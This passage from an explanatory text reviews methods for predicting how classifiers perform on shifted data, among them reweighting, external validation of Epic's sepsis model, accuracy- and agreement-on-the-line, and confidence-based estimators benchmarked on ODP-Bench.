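Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five sets of tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, from the US census and from traffic records. They found 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87.2% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs due mainly to concept shift at 80%.) The pairs they examined most closely were these:

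| Old data → new data | What the model predicts | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% |
| California → South Dakota | Income | 9.9 | 65% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Moving home | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York → Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health cover | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
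| 2010 → 2017 | Public health cover | 6.4 | 13% |
| Mostly young → mostly older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people, because they found hardly any natural pairs in which a change in the inputs caused most of the fall in accuracy. The 169 pairs are not a random sample of shifts, since each had to show a large fall in accuracy. Small falls may have a different mix of causes.

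If a model loses 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico and 89% of that loss is concept shift, reweighting would predict a drop of only about one point, even if it corrected perfectly for the different mix of people.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these shifts. Incomes depend partly on things that the census table leaves out, and these differ from place to place. When the team added a variable for people's ability to speak English and retrained the income model, the drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. So much of the apparent concept shift came from a difference between people that the first model's inputs did not record. Similarly, if the new office's long documents are harder because they are poor scans, and the records give only length, the extra errors will count as concept shift. Once somebody records scan quality,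 reweighting can correct for them, provided the test included some poor scans.

Reweighting may work better for pictures and text. The pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to find the right answer, so Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shifts to be rarer there, unless the labels are very unreliable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast, and its experiments on tabular data cover a wider range, with 7,650 pairs of places from three census data sets.

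### The sepsis model that did worse elsewhere

Hospital records are tabular data with many missing variables, and hospitals regularly buy models that somebody else has tested. The best-known case is a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

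Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model, which hundreds of hospitals were using at the time, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Reweighting Epic's test patients to resemble Michigan's could not have predicted all of this fall, because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes alone, a definition that one of the Michigan researchers calls imprecise in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). Reweighting a patient's result doesn't change whether the record counts that patient as having sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although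 doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

Results from more hospitals help separate the possible causes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model, covering 11 sites, and reported an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one network. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did.

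Label shift alone can't explain this, even though the frequency of sepsis differs so much. Under label shift, the distribution of scores among patients with sepsis is the same at every hospital, as is the distribution among patients without it. The chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it would then be the same everywhere, however common sepsis was. Something else about the patients must differ. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick. Reweighting by recorded illnesses might predict part of that difference, if the model does equally well on similar patients in different hospitals.

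Some of Epic's other models performed closer to Epic's own test results. For the one that warns of a patient's general deterioration, Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 15 sites, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests. Epic's figure would therefore have predicted the average almost exactly, but individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. For a model meant to identify patients who may need end-of-life care, the average was 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

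One could instead subtract a typical drop from the past score. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that when studies compared a model's AUROC on its original patients and on patients from elsewhere, it was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the second group. Subtracting 0.1 would have been far too much for the deterioration model and slightly too little for the end-of-life model.

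In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had done so. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have missed many more cases than it expected, or raised many more false alarms, even though the AUROC was high at both.

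### Estimating from another hospital's published statistics

Reweighting requires some knowledge of the new patients. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines results from several studies into an estimate for a chosen population, but needs individual records from every study and from that population. Privacy rules and commercial interests often prevent hospitals from sharing these records, but many hospitals publish summary statistics, such as the share of their patients who smoke.

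El-Hay and Yanover (2022) use only such statistics in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*. They look for weights on one hospital's patients that make the weighted averages match the averages published by another. Usually infinitely many sets of weights would do this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights. They then compute the model's AUROC on the weighted patients. If the new office in the document example published only that 70% of its documents are long, this method would give the same weights as before, 0.375 and 3.5.

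Medical papers often report statistics separately for patients with and without the outcome, and the method can match both sets. Matching both uses some information about the right answers at the new hospital, so the method can partly correct for label shift and concept shift as well. The argument from two worlds no longer fully applies, because worlds with different published statistics no longer look the same.

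El-Hay and Yanover first tried the method on simulated patients. They changed both the patients' features and the effect of two of those features on the outcome, then gave the method the mean and variance of every feature, separately for patients with and without the outcome. The model's AUROC fell from about 0.84 to 0.73, so reusing the old figure would have given an error of about 0.11. With 5,000 patients, the method's average error was 0.011 when the correlations between features barely changed, 0.019 when they changed moderately and 0.043 when they changed a lot.

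The errors grow because averages don't show which features occur together. Two hospitals can have the same share of smokers and the same share of diabetics, even though most of the smokers are diabetic in only one of them. More detailed statistics would help. *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome Leveraging Summary Statistics With Source Individual-level Data* (2020) uses a similar kind of reweighting to recalibrate a risk model for a new group of patients. When features are strongly correlated, it suggests using statistics on one feature within groups defined by another.

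The method did well on real records when El-Hay and Yanover divided a single British database. They trained models on patients over 34 to predict complications of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and estimated the models' AUROC on younger patients. They left age out of the features to imitate a hidden difference between hospitals. The estimates were close to the true values, although the models' performance differed a lot between the two groups. When the models were trained on English patients and the new patients were Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish, the estimates were also much closer to the true values than the unadjusted figure was. However, all of these patients' outcomes were recorded in the same database and defined in the same way.

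In a harder test, El-Hay and Yanover took three scores that predict strokes in women with an irregular heartbeat, and used published statistics on age and illnesses to estimate how well each would do in databases from elsewhere. For a score called ATRIA, six databases had the necessary figures for women of all ages. The true AUROC lay within the estimate's 95% interval in three of them. In two others it lay outside the interval, but the estimate was still closer to it than the unadjusted figure was. Results for the other two scores were similar.

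The old and new results also partly describe different outcomes, as with Epic's billing codes, and no choice of weights could fix that. The British records come from general practices, which may not record a stroke if the patient dies, so El-Hay and Yanover counted deaths along with strokes when they measured the scores there.

We can sometimes tell that the method has failed. If the other hospital reports that some of its patients take a certain drug and nobody in the first hospital does, no weighting of the first hospital's patients can reproduce the published share. But El-Hay and Yanover also have to assume that the true population is close to the one their weights produce, which they cannot fully check.

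Published statistics may also be more useful for some measures of performance than for others. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used figures from a published meta-analysis to weight patients while training models, then tested the models on other groups of patients. The weights improved average calibration for models trained on four of the five groups, most where the unweighted model was badly calibrated. They helped much less with ranking patients by risk.

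## Can a new score be read off a line fitted to other models?

The corrections described so far start from one system's own results, but other systems' results can help too. If the new office has already checked the work of ten earlier document systems, and all ten also have scores on the original test, we can use the drops in their scores to estimate the drop for an eleventh. This works only if accuracy falls in a regular way across systems, as it often does for image classifiers.

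### The rebuilt test sets

Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Newer models might therefore have scored well partly because their designers had tuned them to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set of 10,000 new photographs in the same way as the first. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same years and had paid annotators pick out the ones that belonged to a given class. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

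Every model did worse on the new photographs. The most accurate ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, whereas the newest models should have gained less on the new test if tuning to the old photographs had caused the drops. Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the ten photographs in each class that the most annotators had picked, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the old test, instead of 12 points lower. These scores also lay close to a line, but a different one, so a forecaster needs a line fitted to scores from the setting being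 forecast.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines under many other shifts. They scored more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on data like their training data and on shifted data. The last column below gives the share of the variation in the scores on shifted data that a straight line accounts for, after a rescaling explained in the next part.

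| Old data → new data | Models | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 99.0% |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 → 2016–2018 | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photographs → other cameras (models that first learned from ImageNet) | 66 | 88.1% |
| Wildlife photographs → other cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 53.6% |

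On several of these shifts, Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, stopped training early or used only part of the training data. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. The bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 does not imply this regularity, since it allows the new scores to scatter widely whenever the old and new data differ greatly.

### Reading off a score

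A straight line through plain percentages cannot hold everywhere. For CIFAR-10 it is

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points,

which gives a model with 40% on the old test an impossible −5% on the new one. Researchers therefore usually fit the line on the probit scale. This replaces each percentage by the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The line is then

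probit of new accuracy = a × probit of old accuracy + b.

To predict a new model's score, a forecaster converts the earlier models' scores to probits, fits a line with slope a and intercept b, applies it to the new model's score on the old test, and converts the result back to a percentage.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.35. A model with 80% on the old test has a probit of 0.84, and 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49, or about 69%, a loss of 11 points. A model with 90% has a probit of 1.28, and 1.28 − 0.35 = 0.93, or about 82%, a loss of 8 points. A model with 50% would lose 14 points and one with 99% would lose about 1. Subtracting the first model's 11 points from the other models' scores would therefore give the wrong prediction for all three.

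These invented figures are close to real ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 to 50 models on the rebuilt ImageNet. That line also turns 80% into 69% and 90% into 82%.

A few very weak models can raise the share of variation the line explains, as they did in the tests by Yu and colleagues, so a forecaster also needs to know how far individual models lie from the line. Mania and Sra (2020) report these distances in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* for 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had scored. The plain line missed one model by 4.4 points, while the probit line missed none by more than 1 point. Even a one-point error is larger than the gaps between the best models. The model that ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and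 the model that ranked fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test to one decimal place.

Fitting the line requires earlier models' scores on the new data, so somebody must have labelled those data. Running the new model on them directly would be more reliable, so the line is for cases where that isn't possible. For example, a hospital might publish the scores of earlier systems but be unable to share its patients' records, or a company might announce its model's score on the old test without releasing the model.

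### Why the scores line up

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line, though they stress that it should not be taken as the true explanation. Each photograph has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it is right half the time when its skill equals the photograph's difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

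Φ(s − τ) is the chance that a standard normal random number Z is below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that Z + τ is below s. Since Z and τ are independent and normal, their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

and its probit is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Now let z₁ be the probit of a classifier's accuracy on the old test set, z₂ the probit on the new one, and give μ and σ the same subscripts. The old result implies that s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the formula for z₂ gives

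z₂ = [√(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)] × z₁ + (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The slope and intercept depend only on the two test sets, not on a classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope is 1 if the difficulties are equally spread out in both sets, and the intercept is negative if the new photographs are harder on average. With σ = 1 in both sets, the intercept of −0.35 in the example would mean that the average difficulty had risen by 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5.

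The model assumes that a photograph is equally difficult for every classifier. If one classifier does poorly on pictures taken at night and another on close-ups, a new test set with more night pictures will lower the first one's score but not the second's, and one of them will fall off the line.

Mania and Sra explain the line without assigning difficulties, starting from the observation that classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that three classifiers are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of the old photographs, and that each gets right everything the weaker ones do. Then all three are right on 60% of the photographs, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If both of these 10% groups grow to 15% in the new data, the middle classifier is still halfway between the other two, so the three scores lie on a line. But if the first group grows to 40% and the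 second disappears, the new accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle classifier 20 points off the line through the other two. The scores line up only if the shift doesn't change the sizes of such groups too unevenly.

Real classifiers come fairly close to this pattern. In every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the photographs that only the weaker model got right made up less than 9% of the total. In 76% of pairs, they made up less than 5%. Mania and Sra measured how much the groups changed in size between the old and the rebuilt ImageNet. They proved that, for a shift of that size, a classifier with 70% accuracy can be at most 5.5 points off the line through classifiers with 60% and 80% accuracy if the three are perfectly nested, as in the example. If the three made their mistakes independently, it could be 16.3 points off.

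This explains why the scores lie near a line but not why they lie within a point of it. It also makes the probit scale look less special, because two joined straight segments fitted the plain percentages almost as well. Still, the explanation suggests a check that a forecaster can make before trusting the line, which is to count how often the new model fails on the old test where weaker models succeed. If the count is high, the new model may not behave like those models on the new data either.

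Models with unusual training are the most likely to leave the line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These classifiers formed a line of their own and lost less accuracy on a rebuilt test set than the ordinary models. Mania and Sra point to CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. When they wrote, it was the only model that did better on the rebuilt ImageNet test set than its score on the original implied, and they guess that its mistakes differ from those of earlier models. But extra training data doesn't always have this effect. Models trained on ImageNet and then on satellite photographs stayed on the same line as models trained only on satellite photographs. On the wildlife photographs, the two kinds of model followed different trends.

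Some shifts produce no usable line for any group of models. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation in the new scores. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. The worst case was a set of breast tissue slides, where models that were right on 95% of slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

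### Replacing labels with agreement

Baek and colleagues estimate the line without any labels from the new data. They count how often each pair among many neural networks gives the same answer, which they can do on both the old and new inputs because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. They plot each pair's agreement on the new inputs against its agreement on the old ones, using the probit scale. When the networks' accuracies lie on a line, their agreements do too, and the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.

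Suppose that pairs of document systems that agreed on 80% of the old documents agree on 69% of the new office's, and that pairs that agreed on 90% now agree on 82%. On the probit scale, the agreement line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.35. A system that was right on 84% of the old documents has a probit of 0.99. Its estimated probit for the new office is 0.99 − 0.35 = 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, and nobody there has had to check any answers to get this estimate.

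Baek and colleagues fitted two lines for each shift. The last two columns of this table give each line's value for a model that scored 90% on the old test.

| New data | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | New score from accuracy line | New score from agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 82% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 80% | 81% |
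| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 75% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 76% | 80% |

The agreement line gives the higher figure in every row, though mostly by only a point or so.

A refined version also uses the new model's own agreements with the others. For any pair of models on the line,

average probit of their new accuracies = probit of their new agreement + a × (average probit of their old accuracies − probit of their old agreement).

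Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without new labels. Three models are enough, because they form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknowns. Baek and colleagues report average errors of about 2 points or less on most shifts where the accuracies lay on a line, and about 5 points on two shifts where they did not. Someone with only one model can use copies saved at different stages of its training, though this gave slightly worse estimates.

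Scattered agreements suggest that the accuracies are scattered too, which provides a partial check on the method. On the tissue slides, lines accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement, so a forecaster could have seen from the agreements alone that old scores would predict new ones poorly. But nobody can fully explain why the two lines match, and the match seems to be limited to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreements follow a different line from their accuracies.

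### When better models do worse

Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this with pictures that contain spurious correlations. In one data set, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so a model can do well in training by looking at the background. The researchers trained 500 models on each data set. Typically, 90% of the training pictures came from the common group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and 10% came from the rare group, with the backgrounds swapped. The new data contained both groups in equal numbers.

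The models' accuracies on the two groups followed a curve, even on the probit scale. Over part of the curve, models that did better on the common group did worse on the rare one. For example, a model that is right on 85% of the common group and 60% of the rare group scores 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5% on the old data, while a model that is right on 95% and 50% scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. On the new data, which is split evenly between the groups, both score 72.5%, so the second model's 8-point lead on the old data does not predict a higher score on the new data.

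Liang and colleagues confirmed the cause by varying how strongly the misleading feature correlated with the right answer, while keeping the number of training pictures and the group sizes fixed. The relation became more curved as the correlation grew stronger. In data sets with a rare group but no spurious correlation, the accuracies lay on a line when plotted on the probit scale.

Estimating accuracy from how often models agree gives results that are too high when the models rely on a spurious correlation. If most of them label every indoor dog a cat, they agree on a wrong answer. In this experiment, only the proportions of the two groups change, so reweighting would have worked better for anyone who had recorded each picture's group.

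Researchers disagree about how often such curves arise in practice, because the evidence for straight lines comes from data sets chosen as benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are meant to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand. If the new photographs come from a different camera but still show cows on grass, a model that relies more on the grass will do better on both sets, and the scores will lie on a rising line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) argues that a benchmark tests for this weakness reliably if the misleading pattern is reversed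 or much weaker in the new data. It also argues that benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong rising line.

If this is right, the many straight lines in the table from Miller and colleagues are weak evidence of how often one will hold in a hospital or an office, because they come from the kinds of shift that people have put into benchmarks.

### Reversed trends inside a straight line

Even when a line fits the models' scores on a benchmark well, the benchmark can contain many examples on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a program that gives every new example a weight between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation between the models' old scores and their scores on the selected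 examples as negative as possible, while keeping the selection close to a chosen size. They tested each selection on models not used in the search.

In one test, models were trained to recognise animals in photographs from cameras at three locations, then tested on photographs from a fourth. Over all the new photographs, the correlation between the models' scores at the old locations and at the new one was 0.89. Over a selection of 1,000 of the new photographs, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The remaining photographs tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

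The chest X-ray result is more worrying. The task was to detect anything abnormal in an X-ray, and the new X-rays came from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 new X-rays but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of them (77%). This is possible because a correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how steep it is. If a better model loses 2 points on 77% of the X-rays and gains 20 points on the rest, its overall score still rises by about 3 points. A hospital that chose the model that scored best on the old X-rays would then get worse results for most of its patients, even though the line correctly predicted a higher average.

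The program was built to find reversed trends, so its selections don't show what a typical group of patients would experience. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead selected the examples that the most models got wrong, the correlation was weak rather than negative, so the program's selections are not simply the hardest examples. Random selections kept the strong positive trend. The size of the reversed group also varied a lot. On a benchmark of drawings, the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or below was only 6% of the data. In the abstract of their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues say that the positive correlation is often a product of averaging over different kinds of example, but in the conference version they say only that it can be.

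The search also requires labels for the new data, so a forecaster cannot use it to spot the problem in advance. The line is safest for predicting the average score over a mix of cases like the one it was fitted to. If a hospital starts to receive more patients of a kind that reverses the trend, the old line will overestimate the best models' scores.

Most of this evidence comes from images. Miller and colleagues note that researchers who rebuilt a reading comprehension test also found that scores fell close to a line. But Salaudeen and colleagues found a reversed trend in text too. They tested 710 models that label online comments as toxic or harmless, and on a selection of 25,000 comments, nearly half of the new data, models with higher scores on the old data tended to do worse.

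Those models ranged from BERT (2018) to GPT-2 (2019), so the result may not carry over to current language models. People also usually give current models instructions instead of training them on labelled examples of the task. Miller and colleagues similarly applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 without further training, and those classifiers fell on a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10. A line fitted to models trained on a task could therefore easily give the wrong score for a language model that has only received instructions.

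## Can a system's own confidence stand in for missing labels?

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, and collecting these probabilities on new inputs takes almost no extra work. If the document system were perfectly calibrated in the new office, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so the office could estimate that accuracy without checking any answers or finding other systems to fit a line to. But classifiers tend to be too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that the average confidence of ImageNet classifiers overstated their accuracy on new kinds of picture. Several methods therefore use the old labelled data to correct for this overconfidence.

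### Two ways to correct the confidence

The method that Guillory and colleagues propose, difference of confidences, takes the fall in average confidence as the adjustment:

estimated new accuracy = old accuracy − (average confidence on old data − average confidence on new data).

Suppose the document system was right on 84% of documents in the test, with an average confidence of 91%. In the new office, its average confidence is 82%. Its confidence has fallen by 9 points, so its estimated accuracy there is 84% − 9 points = 75%. This assumes that the system is 7 points too confident in both places. If it is 15 points too confident in the new office, its true accuracy there is 67% and the estimate is 8 points too high.

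Accuracy may also fall faster than confidence. Guillory and colleagues allow for this by measuring both on artificially damaged pictures and fitting a line. If accuracy had dropped 1.5 points there for each point of confidence, the estimate for the office would be 84% − 13.5 = 70.5%. They tested the method on natural changes, such as sketches and video frames, where using the old accuracy as the estimate was wrong by 23 points on average. They report that it cut the error by about 46% compared with other methods. Some of those methods instead fitted a line to a distance between the old and new data, and did worse on the natural changes than uncorrected average confidence.

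Average thresholded confidence counts the system as right on a new input if its confidence is above a threshold, and wrong if it is below. The threshold is set so that the share of old inputs below it matches the known error rate on the old data. The document system got 16 of 100 test documents wrong, so we put the threshold just above the 16 lowest confidence values. Suppose this is 70%. If 27 of 100 documents in the new office have a confidence below 70%, the estimated error there is 27% and the estimated accuracy is 73%.

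The 16 documents below the threshold need not be the 16 that the system got wrong. Perhaps it got only 9 of them wrong, along with 7 of the 84 above the threshold. The 7 correct documents below the threshold and the 7 errors above it cancel out in the test, but may not elsewhere. If documents above and below the threshold were wrong as often in the new office as in the test, the system would make 27 × 9/16 + 73 × 7/84 ≈ 21 errors per 100 documents. Its accuracy would be 79%, so the method would have exaggerated the fall. That exaggeration may help in practice, because a system that becomes overconfident on new inputs makes more errors than its confidence suggests.

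*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which introduced the method, reports estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It found that the old threshold often suited the new data, but gives no general reason why it should.

### Using the answers as a group

A system can be confident about every document and still be wrong in an obvious way, for example by calling them all invoices. Confidence optimal transport can detect this by using the earth mover's distance to match the system's predictions on the new data to the right answers in the old data. The penalty for matching an input to an answer is 1 minus the probability the system assigned to that answer for that input, and the lowest possible average penalty is the estimated error.

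Suppose half of the old documents were invoices and half were contracts, and the system says "invoice" with 90% confidence for each of ten new documents. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. But the matching has to assign five of the ten to "contract", with a mismatch of 0.9 each, and the other five to "invoice", with a mismatch of 0.1 each. The average mismatch is 0.5, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. This estimate is sensible if the new office has as many contracts as invoices, but badly wrong if it handles only invoices. A variant applies a threshold to the mismatches, much as average thresholded confidence does to confidence.

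*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a score called the nuclear norm, which is also high only when predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. With two classes, the score is 1 if the system is certain of every answer and assigns half the documents to each class, 0.71 if it is certain that every document is an invoice, and 0.5 if it gives every document even odds. Like the matching, the score can mislead when most of the new data really do belong to one class. It can rank models or data sets, but converting it into a percentage accuracy takes a further step.

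Neighbourhood invariance uses the system's answers instead of its stated probabilities. It makes several slightly altered copies of each new picture, for example by cropping or brightening it, and counts how often the system gives them all the same answer. A system that changes its answer when a picture becomes a little brighter probably wasn't relying on the animal in it. But a stable answer can still be wrong. The method is also harder to apply to text, because altering a text slightly without changing its meaning is harder than brightening a picture.

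### How well do these methods rank models?

The broadest test is ODP-Bench, in which Yu and colleagues applied ten methods to 1,444 models and 29 data sets. For each data set, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Many earlier papers compared only models with the same architecture, where most correlations were above 0.95. ODP-Bench compares models with different architectures, as someone choosing a model would.

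The table shows some of the results. The agreement method is the one that counts how often pairs of models give the same answer.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Invariance | Agreement | Optimal transport | Average of all ten | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.746 | 9 |
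| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 0.705 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.357 | 0.565 | 5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife, other cameras) | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0 |
| RxRx1 (cells, other laboratory batches) | 0.983 | −0.738 | −0.538 | 0.979 | 0.885 | 0.305 | 6 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue, another hospital) | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.796 | 0.185 | 2 |
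| TerraInc (animals, other cameras) | 0.370 | 0.282 | 0.355 | 0.422 | −0.122 | 0.157 | 0 |
| CelebA (blond men only) | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.922 | 0.042 | 0 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of ill women only) | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.248 | 1 |

Nearly every method works on CIFAR-10-C, and earlier papers mostly tested on artificial damage of this kind. Natural changes are much harder, with some exceptions, such as NICO++. Yu and colleagues think NICO++ is easy because changing the background mostly changes the mix of inputs without changing the right answers, as in covariate shift.

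No method works on every data set. Judged by the full set of correlations, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 data sets, thresholded confidence on 19, the thresholded version of optimal transport on 18, plain optimal transport on 7 and difference of confidences on 5. The nuclear norm was also effective on only 7, although Deng and colleagues found it the most reliable score in their own tests, both for ranking models and for following one model across data sets. Invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image data sets. The averages in the table are somewhat too low because one of the ten methods ranked models backwards on most data sets. Without it, the average on CIFAR-10-C would be 0.92. Reversing its scores would not be safe, since it was among the few methods with a positive correlation on CheXpert.

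Difference of confidences may score low partly because of how the benchmark uses it. Yu and colleagues describe the measure as the difference alone, without the model's old accuracy. That would rank models by how much accuracy they are expected to lose, so a model that falls from 90% to 80% would rank below one that falls from 60% to 55%.

A person using the same method to pick a model from this table could do very well or very badly, depending on the dataset. Agreement ranks models almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet, but on the tissue slides it tends to rank the worst ones highest. A rank correlation over all models also doesn't quite measure what that person needs, since only the top models matter. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, one method put most models in the wrong order, yet 82% of those it placed in the top tenth belonged there.

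### Confidently wrong about blond men

The methods did worst on three data sets that each consist of a single difficult subgroup: blond men in CelebA, ill women in CheXpert, and waterbirds against land backgrounds in a partly artificial set of pictures. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident about such groups, and that the CelebA models, for example, are overconfident about blond men because they link blond hair with women.

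Suppose two models classify images of 100 blond men, and the threshold from the old data is 80% confidence for both. The first model relies heavily on the link between blond hair and women. It classifies 30 of the men correctly, but its confidence is above 80% on 95 of the 100, so the method estimates its accuracy at 95%. The second model relies less on the link. It classifies 60 correctly, but its confidence is above 80% on only 70, so the method estimates its accuracy at 70% and ranks it below the first model, even though it is more accurate.

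Methods that don't use confidence can make the same mistake. Brightening a picture of a man doesn't change what it shows, so the first model keeps giving the same wrong answer and gets a high score for invariance. Other models trained on the same pictures will make the same error and therefore agree with the first model.

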